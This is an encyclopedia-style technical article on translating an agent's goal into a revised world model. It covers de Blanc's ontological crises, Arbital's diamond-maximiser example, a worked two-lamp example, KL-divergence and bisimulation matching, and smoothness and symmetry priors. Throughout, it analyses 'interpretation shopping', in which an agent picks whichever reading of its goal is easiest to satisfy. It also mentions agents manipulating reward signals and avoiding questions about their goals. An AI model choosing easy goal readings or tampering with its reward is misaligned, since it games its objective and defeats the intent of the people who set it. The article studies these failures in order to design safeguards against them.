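# Value-blind translation of goals between world models

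## Why a goal needs translating, and how an agent can pick the easy reading

Value-blind translation is a proposed safeguard for artificial agents that revise their model of the world while pursuing a goal. The goal refers to things in that model, so when the model changes, the goal may have several possible meanings, some much easier to satisfy than others. An agent that compares these meanings by how well it would score under each will tend to choose an easy one. The safeguard is to choose the meaning by a rule that does not depend on how easy it is to satisfy. No single paper presents this safeguard under this name. Its parts come from work on agents whose world model develops beyond the one in which someone wrote their goal, and from work on agents that learn their goals from people or tamper with the source of their own reward.

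### World models and ontological crises

A world model, or ontology, consists of the states, objects and laws that an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. A utility function gives each state in the model a number for how much the agent wants it. Programmers can assign numbers only to states that the model contains, so if the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the old numbers don't apply to them. An agent whose goal refers to a world model it no longer believes is in an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Until the agent resolves the crisis, it cannot compare plans because it cannot score their outcomes.

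The repair is a translation, which maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. To score a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and uses its utility. In de Blanc's notation, the old model is O₀, the new one is O₁, the utility function is U: O₀ → ℝ and the translation is φ: O₁ → O₀. The composition U∘φ then assigns a utility to every state of the new model, and the whole difficulty is in choosing φ.

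The standard illustration is an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The main account of it is *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Diamond is a good test because its definition seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent that considers only universes of classical atoms, so it can apply the counting function directly to any future it can represent. The agent weights these universes by how well they predict its camera images and takes the action it expects to produce the most diamond.

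Then the camera shows the results of experiments in nuclear physics. The agent has no hypothesis in which nuclei exist. Arbital suggests that the simplest atomic universe that still predicts the images contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the camera. The agent then tries to make diamond outside the simulation, in a universe that does not exist. Letting the agent believe in nuclei does not help if its counting function finds no "carbon" in nuclear universes and returns the same number for all of them. Such an agent ignores nearly all the worlds it thinks probable and acts only for the few that contain indivisible carbon, as if it had never believed in nuclei.

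A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its surrounding electrons, that a bond is a sharing of electrons, and that it should keep making diamond. Arbital calls the task of producing this behaviour the utility rebinding problem, and offers no formula that solves it. The entry also separates two difficulties. The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they may know but be unable to find the part of the agent's model that represents it. Most of what follows concerns a situation simpler than either, in which both models can be understood and the only open question is which new states correspond to which old ones.

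Two ways of trying to avoid translation both have problems. One is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. The other is to have the agent ask its programmers whenever its goal becomes unclear. But, as Arbital points out, the agent's concept of a programmer also belongs to the old model, so an agent that can no longer identify carbon may not be able to identify its programmers either.

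The remaining option is for people to rewrite the goal by hand each time the model changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the problem had not yet become a practical one because programmers still controlled the representation and found it easier to step in than to automate the repair. This argument weakens as agents revise their own models more often and with less supervision. A more efficient representation is also more likely to trigger the problem than new physics is. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of, and a change of representation is enough to break the link between goal and model.

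### Why several readings can fit everything the agent has seen

A reading is one candidate version of the old goal in the new model. The diamond maximiser faces a choice of readings as soon as it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The old definition doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond, because the old model had no neutrons. The definition could be extended to "six protons" or to "six protons and six neutrons". Both readings give the same score to a stone that contains only carbon-12, but different scores to one that contains other carbon isotopes. Learning more physics would not settle whether the agent should want carbon-14, which is why Arbital describes drawing such boundaries as itself a question of value.

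Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that models at different levels of detail do not line up perfectly, which is a general reason to expect this kind of trouble. They add that people's values refer to high-level things such as tables, chairs and friends, so a revolution in particle physics leaves those values mostly unchanged. This does not help when people revise the high-level concepts themselves, and about that case they say only that they would like to have something to say.

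A similar gap arises in machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask how a system that learns values from labelled examples could detect the dimensions along which its examples carry no information. They call this ambiguity identification, and they want the system to ask its operators about the ambiguities it finds. Translation raises the same problem if we treat the agent's past as the set of examples. Two features of the world that have always varied together look like one feature, so the old model has a single term for them. When the goal uses that term, nothing in the agent's past shows which feature it refers to.

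Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a sensible default for easy cases. If a valued thing X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take X's place in the utility function unless some further consideration weighs against it. When one old concept turns out to have covered two different things, it is less obvious, according to the entry, which of them should take its place. The discussion from here on uses a small example of this second case.

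### Two lamps

An agent's old model contains one lamp. Its goal is "lamp on", with utility 10 for the on state and 0 for the off state. The agent then adopts a better model with two lamps, A and B. They have always switched together, which is why the old model had only one. The agent has now found that it can light them separately, with a utility penalty of 1 for A and 3 for B. Both lamps are off at the start. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

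The new model has four states: neither lamp lit, only A lit, only B lit, and both lit. Experience covers the first and the last. The old model classed the first as "off" and the last as "on", so a reading that respects the record must give them 0 and 10. The two mixed states have never occurred, and the record leaves them open. If each mixed state must count wholly as "off" or wholly as "on", there are two choices for each and so four readings. If partial credit is possible there are infinitely many, of which the most natural gives half credit for each lamp. (In de Blanc's terms, half credit is a translation that sends a mixed state to "on" with probability one half. His maps allow such probabilities.)

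The attainable value, or ease, of a reading is the highest utility the agent expects to reach if that reading is its goal. Here it is the utility the best plan achieves minus the utility lost in carrying it out.

| Reading | Utility if only A is lit | Utility if only B is lit | Utility if both are lit | Best plan | Attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lit | 10 | 0 | 10 | light A | 10 − 1 = 9 |
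| B lit | 0 | 10 | 10 | light B | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Both lit | 0 | 0 | 10 | light both | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| At least one lit | 10 | 10 | 10 | light A | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Half credit for each | 5 | 5 | 10 | light both | 10 − 4 = 6 |

In the last row, half credit also rewards partial plans. Lighting only A would yield 5 − 1 = 4 and lighting only B would yield 5 − 3 = 2, so lighting both is still best.

### Interpretation shopping

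Interpretation shopping means choosing a reading because its attainable value is high. In the example, an agent that does this chooses "A lit" or "at least one lit", which tie at 9. Under either reading, it lights A and stops. If the person who set the goal needed light from lamp B, the agent has spent 1 and delivered nothing, but it still values the result at 9.

An agent can shop for an easy reading of its goal without doing anything that looks like scheming. Suppose a designer leaves the reading open and lets the planner search over pairs of a plan and a reading for the highest score. The search will return the reading with the highest attainable value. The nearest published precedent, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), concerns learning from people. It describes an agent that avoids asking which of two candidate goals is correct because it expects the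 answer to be the harder one.

Shopping favours loose readings. "At least one lit" gives every state at least as much utility as any other reading in the table, so no change in the costs can make another reading easier. The same is true of the diamond maximiser and carbon-14. The "six protons" reading counts every diamond that the stricter reading counts, and some more, so a shopper never does worse by adopting it. The looser reading may well be the right one in that case, but the shopper would adopt it even if it were wrong.

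The comparison also assumes that the readings share a scale. Multiplying a utility function, costs included, by a positive number doesn't change which plans are best. Doubling everything under "both lit" raises its attainable value from 6 to 12, so it now beats "A lit", although an agent with that goal would behave exactly as before. The lamp example has a natural common scale because every reading translates the same old goal, with its value of 10, and the costs are in the same units throughout. Readings from separate sources may not share a scale, and then "the easiest reading" is undefined until somebody decides how to compare them.

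### What a blind rule may depend on

A value-blind rule chooses a reading without regard to attainable value, which is how well the agent could do under each reading. The rule may use the two world models, the record of what the agent has seen, statements by the designers, and even the utility function. One such rule is "Give the unseen states as little credit as possible", which selects "both lit" whatever the lamps cost.

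A goal-blind rule is stricter. It is value-blind and also depends only on the two world models, not on the utility function. The least-credit rule is not goal-blind. It treats a mixed state as "off" when the goal is "lamp on" and as "on" when the goal is "lamp off", because those readings give the least credit. The correspondence between the models therefore changes with the goal. A rule that sends every mixed state halfway between "off" and "on" gives the same correspondence for both goals. However, keeping the utility function out of the inputs is not enough to make a rule goal-blind. The rule "match the old lamp to whichever new lamp takes fewer steps to light" uses only the models, but it still favors the easier option in any world where more steps mean more effort.

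To pass the test for blindness, an agent must choose the same reading when the costs or the starting state change but the evidence about what corresponds to what does not. If the costs in the example are swapped, so that A costs 3 and B costs 1, the attainable value of "A lit" falls to 7 and that of "B lit" rises to 9, so a shopper that had chosen "A lit" switches to "B lit". The shopper also switches if the costs stay as they were but B is already lit when the agent begins to plan, because "B lit" is then worth 10 at no cost, against 9 for "A lit". Neither change alters anything about the old lamp, and the least-credit rule returns "both lit" every time.

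Passing the test once proves little. A shopper that settles ties in favour of "at least one lit" looks blind because it returns that reading whatever the costs, since no other reading in the table can have a lower cost. If the tester removes that reading and repeats the swap, the same shopper switches from "A lit" to "B lit". A tester therefore has to vary the list of candidates as well as the costs. The test also holds the evidence fixed, so it cannot show whether the agent could act to change the evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) addresses that problem, and calls a learning process uninfluenceable when background facts about the environment wholly determine the goal.

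A rule that picks the reading whose name comes first in the alphabet is perfectly value-blind but has no other merit, so the defence needs more than blindness. It needs a criterion, a positive ground for preferring one reading to another, such as how closely the structures of the two models match under it. It also needs commitment, meaning that the designers fix the rule before anyone, including the agent, knows which reading will turn out to be easy. De Blanc suggests a strong version in which, before the programmers switch the agent on, their system translates the utility function into every model the agent might adopt. Finally, the defence needs separation between the interpreter, the process that fixes the reading, and the optimiser, the process that plans to satisfy it, so that the optimiser's estimates of what it could achieve never reach the interpreter.

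## Matching the structure and predictions of two world models

An agent's old and new models describe the same world, so under a good translation they should give the same predictions about what happens when the agent acts and what its sensor readings will be afterwards. De Blanc's criterion builds on this idea by scoring each candidate translation on how well it lets either model substitute for the other. The agent adopts the translation with the best score.

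### World models as tables of probabilities

The method covers finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The sensors then report a symbol with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model with n states consists of one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, plus a sensor matrix A with a row for each symbol and a column for each state. Every column is a probability distribution. For instance, column 3 of Tˣ lists the chances of landing in each state after taking action x in state 3.

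The two models can be compared because they use the same actions and sensor symbols, which belong to the agent's body and not to its theory of the world. Their hidden states may have nothing obvious in common, but both models predict the same kind of sensor report after the same actions.

The translation φ may split a new state between old ones, as the half-credit reading of the lamps does. It is therefore an n₀ × n₁ matrix of probabilities, where n₀ is the number of old states and n₁ the number of new ones. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by the probabilities in the new state's column.

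De Blanc sets three conditions for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels the states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for their labels, φ should be an isomorphism that pairs each state with its counterpart. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. The second condition matters as the limiting case of the third, even though nobody needs to switch to a model identical to the old one. A model with an internal symmetry has more than one isomorphism to its copy, and the conditions do not determine which one φ should be.

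### Bisimulation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

An isomorphism can run in either direction, so the method looks for two maps at once, φ from new states to old and φ⁻¹ from old states to new. The notation is loose because φ⁻¹ is another matrix of probabilities, and no exact inverse exists when the models have different numbers of states.

One of the two ideas behind the score is bisimulation. In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other. Here, bisimulation means that the agent could predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ and, in the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor predictions should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹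 close to A₀.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures "close". For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P makes possible. When P is certain of one outcome, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. A probability of one half costs log 2, or about 0.69. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, with the models' own matrices as P and the translated ones as Q. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

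Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow the paper's prose rather than its printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ. The product φ⁻¹A₀ isn't defined in general, because φ⁻¹ has a column for every old state and A₀ has a row for every sensor symbol. The paper's example has four old states and three symbols.

The expression contains neither the utility function U nor the starting state. The agent composes U with φ only after choosing φ, so the rule is goal-blind. This protects against translations that make the goal easier to satisfy, because a map that counts extra new states as some old state helps an agent that wants to be in that state and hinders one that wants to avoid it.

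### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither". Its goal is to stand at the right end, so location 4 has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The matrices for the old and new models are:

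```
Old model
 move left      move right     sensor
 1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0    left end
 0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0    neither
 0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1    right end
 0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1

New model
 move left      move right     sensor
 1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0    left end
 0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0    neither
 0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1    right end
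 0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
```

No perfect match exists. If the agent counts steps from the left wall, square 4 corresponds to location 4. If it counts back from the right wall, square 4 corresponds to location 3. The best φ that the program found resolves the conflict by splitting the middle square:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
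| Location 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, came out as follows:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Square 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| Square 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| Square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
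| Square 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Composing the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) with φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the five squares. The agent should stand on square 5, the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

De Blanc also observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting state. This holds for the old locations, each of which returns to itself with probability 0.85 or more, but much less for the middle of the new corridor. Square 3 returns to itself with probability 0.28 and is more likely to come back as square 2 or as square 4. Translating five states through four must lose some information, which doesn't affect a goal about the right end but would affect a goal about the middle.

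### A lazy reading of the corridor

An agent that starts at the left reaches square 4 one move sooner than square 5, so a shopper would like square 4 to count as the end. De Blanc grants that, with some stretching, the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. Counting from the left wall supports this.

The sensor term rules out any φ that sends square 4 to location 4. Under such a φ, the old model predicts that the sensor at square 4 will report "right end" with probability 1, while the new model predicts "neither" with probability 1. The divergence for that column is 1 × log(1/0), which is infinite, so no improvement in the other terms can offset it.

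A partial version of the lazy reading incurs only a finite penalty. If φ gives square 4 a probability q of being the old right end, the sensor term rises by −log(1 − q), which is 0.69 when q is one half and 2.3 when q is nine tenths. Adding a small q to the published solution raises the whole objective by about 2q, so this change does not help a search that starts there.

The protection depends on the agent being able to sense the walls. If it couldn't sense them, the sensor terms would be zero for every map. A map that merged squares 4 and 5 into the old right end would then score the same as its mirror image, which merges squares 1 and 2 into the old left end. Only the first map makes the goal easier.

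### What the sensor term does with the two lamps

The method only partly fits the lamp example, because de Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions, and here the agent has gained the ability to light the lamps separately. The sensor term still applies.

Let the sensor report "dark" or "bright". In the old model, "off" always looks dark and "on" always looks bright. In the new model, the sensor reports "dark" when neither lamp is lit, "bright" when both are, and "bright" half the time when exactly one is. If φ gives the state "only A lit" a probability p of being "on", the old model predicts "bright" with probability p. The divergence is

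½ log(½ / p) + ½ log(½ / (1 − p)).

This divergence is zero at p = ½, about 0.51 at p = 0.9, and infinite at p = 0 or p = 1. The same holds for "only B lit". The best map therefore gives each mixed state probability one half of being "on", which is the half-credit reading, and the agent lights both lamps. The lamps' costs did not affect the choice of map. The reading "A lit", which attracts a shopper, has infinite divergence.

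However, the answer depends on the sensor. If one lit lamp always triggers "bright", the same calculation gives "at least one lit", and if one lamp never does, it gives "both lit". Suppose instead that the sensor is nearer to lamp A, and reports "bright" 80 per cent of the time when only A is lit and 20 per cent when only B is. Lighting only A now has utility 8 and a value of 8 − 1 = 7, which beats lighting both. The translated goal now favours the lamp nearer the sensor, although nobody chose the translation to get that result. This is right only if the sensor responds to what the person who set the goal cared about.

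### Shopping among local optima

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The corridor needs two matrices with 20 entries each. A model with 20 two-valued features has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The paper also leaves open how to handle changes in sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous states.

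Another weakness, the search method, matters more for value-blindness. The program used hill climbing, which started from random matrices and kept making changes that improved the score. It can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. Local optima arise because the detour terms multiply the unknown φ by the unknown φ⁻¹, and with a product of unknowns, two good solutions can have worse ones between them. De Blanc found several local optima in the corridor and reported the best of ten runs. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), which learns simplified variables for causal models, notes that local search was adequate for its smaller datasets but may need changes to deal with local minima in larger cases.

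Even when the objective is goal-blind, the choice among the search's results can depend on the goal. The person or agent running the search decides how many random starts to use, when to stop each run and which result to keep. If they can see the translated goal for each run, they can use any of these decisions to shop for an easy goal. For example, they can keep starting new runs until an easy goal appears. If one run in ten ends at an optimum with an easy goal, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, after ten runs, and over 99 per cent after fifty.

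The corridor shows that someone who picks a map for the goal it produces may have to give up little fit. With natural logarithms and the sensor terms given above, the published maps have a total divergence of about 6.9. Sending square 3 wholly to location 2, with the best φ⁻¹ for that choice, gives about 7.3, and by symmetry so does sending it wholly to location 3. If the goal is changed to "stand at location 3", the map that sends square 3 wholly to location 3 lets an agent at the left end fully achieve the goal by walking two squares, while under the other two it must walk three. Anyone willing to accept a divergence within 10 per cent of the best could choose the map with the shorter walk and defend it as a good structural fit.

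Even the published solution isn't quite at an optimum of this objective. Its φ⁻¹ gives location 2 a probability of 0.014 of being square 1. Moving that probability to square 2 improves some terms and worsens none. Either the program stopped slightly early or it used a different sensor term from the one in the prose. The difference has no effect on the goal here, but it shows that the rule for translating goals includes the point where the program stops optimizing.

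A designer can close most of these openings by fixing the random seeds, the number of runs and the stopping condition before anyone computes a translated utility, and then always keeping the result with the lowest divergence. The designer also needs to choose the divergence measure in advance. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric and asked why the paper used it. The full objective is symmetric between the two models, since exchanging them along with φ and φ⁻¹ leaves the total unchanged, but the order of P and Q still matters. Giving square 4 a half share in the old right end adds 0.69 to the sensor term as defined, and would make the term infinite if the order were reversed. Another commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms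 while so many philosophical problems about changing ontologies remained open.

### Later methods for matching models

Researchers have since developed better ways to match models, mostly to compress them or to transfer skills between them. The papers below do not take the further step of using these methods to translate a goal.

*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) removes the local optima, at least for Markov chains, which are models whose states change without any choice of action. It compares two chains by running them side by side. Each chain follows its own probabilities, and neither may depend on the other's future. Every step adds a penalty for the difference between the paired states, with later steps counting for less. The distance between the chains is the lowest total penalty that any such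 pairing can achieve. The paper shows that this equals the standard bisimulation distance and that a linear program can compute it. Every local optimum of a linear program is also a global one, so the starting point cannot lead to a worse fit, although several solutions may tie.

The solution also supplies a translation. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a "soft encoder" and a "soft decoder" from the solution, which give the probability of each state in one chain given a state in the other. These closely resemble φ and φ⁻¹. The paper also fits the parameters of one chain while measuring the distance, which makes the problem nonconvex again. An agent that translates between two finished models would avoid this difficulty.

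Bisimulation distances normally use the difference between two states' rewards as the cost of pairing them. That makes the rule depend on the goal, and it requires rewards for the new states, which the translation is supposed to provide. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance to pairs of models with actions and proves that it is never smaller than the difference between the best values attainable from the two states. This bound is useful for transferring a plan from one model to another, but it is a problem for translation, because two states can be close only if the agent could do about equally well from either. However, the linear program for chains accepts other costs, so a designer could replace the reward difference with a difference in sensor predictions and keep the rule goal-blind.

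Once the reward is deleted, the bisimulation term has a trivial solution, which is to give every state the same representation. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) deleted the reward in *JEPA-Bisim*, using a model that learns from images, so that scenes with the same dynamics but different backgrounds would have similar representations. Their system became more robust to changed backgrounds and visual distractors in a maze task and an object-pushing task, but they had to add a term that keeps representations spread out. A translation that collapsed to the trivial solution would make every state equally good. De Blanc's objective resists collapse because it scores predictions about distinct states and sensor reports in both models.

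A homomorphism is a more demanding kind of match. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) distinguishes a bisimulation metric, which measures the distance between states, from a homomorphism, which maps one decision model to another. The map must preserve the dynamics exactly, and usually the rewards too. Even without the rewards, the corridor has no such map. Moving right from square 5 changes nothing, so square 5 must map to location 4, the only location where moving right also changes nothing. Matching each step left then sends squares 4, 3 and 2 to locations 3, 2 and 1, and square 1 also to location 1. But moving right from square 1 leads to square 2, which maps to location 1, while moving right from location 1 leads to location 2. A rule that required exact structure would therefore fail when a corridor grew by one square.

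Approximate maps can be learned from experience without knowing the goal. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) trained maps between environments, such as video of a real robot arm and a simulation of it, using unpaired random movements. The training is meant to make translating a state and then predicting the next one give the same result as translating the actual next state. Most of the experiments used no rewards. The method also learns a map between actions, which addresses one of the cases de Blanc left open.

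Their work also shows how such maps go wrong. A map could send each moment to the following moment in the other environment and still reverse itself perfectly, so recovering the original state after a round trip is not enough. And when the researchers trained all the networks together, the maps learned to produce invalid states that exploited errors in the network predicting the next step. Part of the remedy was to train that network first and then freeze it. A translator can therefore exploit errors in the model that scores it even when no goal is involved.

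Work on causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one, gives the clearest evidence that a good fit may not identify the right map. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) look for a linear map that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the coarse model's distribution and the translated detailed one. They require that going from coarse to detailed and back recovers the coarse distribution. In their main synthetic tests, they ran each method from 50 starting points and kept the map with the lowest divergence, which is a value-blind way to choose among local optima. But for the distributions they study, if a map V fits perfectly, so does −V, which reverses the sign of every variable. If V is the right map, an agent that used −V instead would translate a goal that rewards high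 values of some quantity into one that rewards low values. When they compressed twelve variables into two, the learned maps grouped the variables correctly and had low divergence, but were far from the true map.

Better optimisation doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) replaces the nonconvex divergence with a condition that a perfect map must satisfy, and its method performs comparably to the earlier ones on synthetic data. Any map that meets the condition still counts as optimal, including the one that reverses the goal.

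## Smoothness, simplicity and concepts that different models share

Even when two models match closely, several maps may fit equally well, and the best-fitting map may still give the agent a goal that nobody wanted. Designers can add criteria based on the shape of the translated utility function or on concepts that both models contain. A few of these criteria are goal-blind, and the others are at best value-blind.

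### Staircases and smooth utility functions

Suppose an agent believes that it lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far right as it can. Its utility function is U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten new ones. The obvious translation is φ(x) = ⌊x/10⌋, which drops the last digit. The composed utility U(φ(x)) is a staircase, flat within each block and 1 higher in the next. The agent gains nothing by moving from 90 to 99, so if movement carries any penalty, it stops at 90.

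One critic of de Blanc's method used this example to argue that U∘φ is probably not the utility function the agent really wants. The old model did not distinguish position 90 from position 99, so U gave them the same utility. U∘φ therefore makes the agent indifferent between them, even though nothing is wrong with φ.

The critic compared the staircase to the jagged edges in a coarse digital image and proposed a similar fix. The designers choose a prior (a probability distribution) over all utility functions on the new model. The agent then adopts the most probable function U′ that meets a constraint. For every old state, the average of U′ over the new states that map to it must equal the old utility. A prior that favours smooth functions should lead to something like x/10. For whole-number positions, x/10 itself narrowly misses the constraint, because the numbers from 10k to 10k + 9 average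 10k + 4.5, so x/10 averages k + 0.45 over that block instead of k. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without affecting any decision, because adding a constant to every outcome does not change which plan is best. If the prior penalises changes of slope, it selects exactly x/10 − 0.45.

The staircase comes from mapping each new position wholly to one old position, but de Blanc's maps can split a new state between several old ones and so avoid it. On the long line, a map could treat position 57 as roughly 82 per cent old position 5 and 18 per cent old position 6, and treat the other positions similarly, so that the composed utility is x/11 and rises steadily from 0 to 9. His published corridor map already splits states like this. If the four old locations have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new squares get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, all different. But his objective has no term that rewards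 smoothness, so nothing in the method rules out a staircase. The objective also assumes that both models use the same time steps, which fails if one step on the new line covers a tenth of an old one.

The critic also doubted that an agent needs to search for φ, since the evidence that leads it to a new model usually suggests the correspondence too. For example, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light, but also came with rules for combining velocities and calculating the effect of acceleration. When the evidence does suggest the correspondence, the agent has no search to steer. In the lamp example, the evidence suggests only part of the correspondence, because discovering the second lamp doesn't settle how to translate the two mixed states.

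A smoothness criterion can determine the utilities of those states. Suppose two states are neighbours if the agent can get from one to the other by flipping one switch, and the recorded states keep their old utilities of 0 and 10. One rule minimises the sum of the squared differences in utility between neighbours. Each mixed state is a neighbour of both recorded states, so if it has utility a, its squared differences add up to a² + (10 − a)², which is smallest at a = 5. The rule therefore selects half credit, and the agent lights both lamps. If the rule uses absolute differences instead, the total is a + (10 − a) = 10 for every a between 0 and 10, and all five readings in the original table tie. The designers therefore have to choose which smoothness rule to use.

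The squared version is goal-blind, even though it works by comparing utility functions. Its solution is always the old utilities multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the two models. Most other priors over utility functions give rules that are only value-blind.

A smoothness rule that measures distance badly can fail even to be value-blind. The critic suggested treating states as near when the agent's actions lead readily from one to the other. Suppose a designer takes "readily" to mean "at low cost" and divides each squared difference by the cost of the switch. With costs of 1 for A and 3 for B, the state "only A lit" gets utility 2.5 and "only B lit" gets 7.5. Swapping the costs swaps the utilities, so the rule fails the test for blindness. It happens to give less credit to the lamp with the lower cost, so it isn't shopping, but its reading still depends on the costs, which have no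 bearing on what the old lamp was. Counting switches and ignoring their costs avoids the problem.

### Symmetry and simplicity

The critic's prior could also favour symmetry. A symmetry of a model is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves its predictions unchanged. Under this prior, states that a symmetry exchanges should have the same utility. Exchanging the names of lamps A and B is a symmetry, so the two mixed states should be equally good. This removes "A lit" and "B lit". It leaves "both lit", "at least one lit" and half credit from the table, along with any other reading that gives both mixed states the same partial credit. A shopper loses little, because "at least one lit" remains and has an attainable value of 9.

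The exchange counts as a symmetry only if the designers leave the costs out of the comparison. Otherwise the criterion would apply only when the lamps cost the same, so the choice of reading would again depend on the costs.

The old goal must also take precedence over symmetry. Reflecting the corridor from left to right is a symmetry if the two moves and the two end-wall reports are swapped as well. But an agent that wants to stand at the right end should not start to value the left end equally. The averaging constraint prevents this by preserving the difference between the old utilities of the two ends, so symmetry affects only what those utilities do not determine.

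Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when a human evaluator's feedback is enough to determine what the evaluator values. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so a scene and its top-to-bottom mirror image look the same, and the evaluator treats them as equally likely. A reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image averages to zero in every view, so adding it to the true reward would not change the feedback. If the learner considers only rewards that respect the symmetries of the square, it excludes this one. If it also assumes that only pressing can earn a reward, the feedback determines the value of everything the hand could do.

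The critic's remaining suggestion is simplicity, which favours utility functions that a short and fast program can compute. What counts as short depends on the programming language, but even setting that aside, simplicity conflicts with symmetry in the lamp example. A program for "A lit" or "B lit" has to check only one lamp, while "both lit" and "at least one lit" require checking both. Simplicity therefore favours the two readings that symmetry removes. If simplicity takes priority, A and B tie, and a shopper would choose the cheaper lamp. A simplicity rule is value-blind if the program's length and running time don't depend on what the agent can achieve, but it isn't goal-blind, because it measures the translated goal itself.

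Weighing these considerations against each other requires a value judgment, and the critic was clear that mathematics would not settle it. For example, an agent might be risk-averse about some resource, preferring a certain amount to an even chance of twice as much, and then discover a second resource that its old model did not contain. Nothing in its goal makes it cautious about the new resource, and nobody can say in advance whether it should be. Unless it learns that the two resources are interchangeable, its attitude will come from the prior, whether or not the designers thought about the case.

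### Linear translations between features

Lang and Forré also define a kind of translation between descriptions of the world that is simpler than a map between states. They describe each course of events by a list of features, each with a number for how strongly it is present, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of those numbers. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the new features into the old ones, so that f_old = Ψ f_new for every possible course of events. If the old goal has weights w, then

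w · f_old = w · (Ψ f_new) = (Ψᵀw) · f_new,

so the translated goal has weights Ψᵀw. The matrix depends on the features and not on w, which makes this a goal-blind rule whenever only one such matrix exists.

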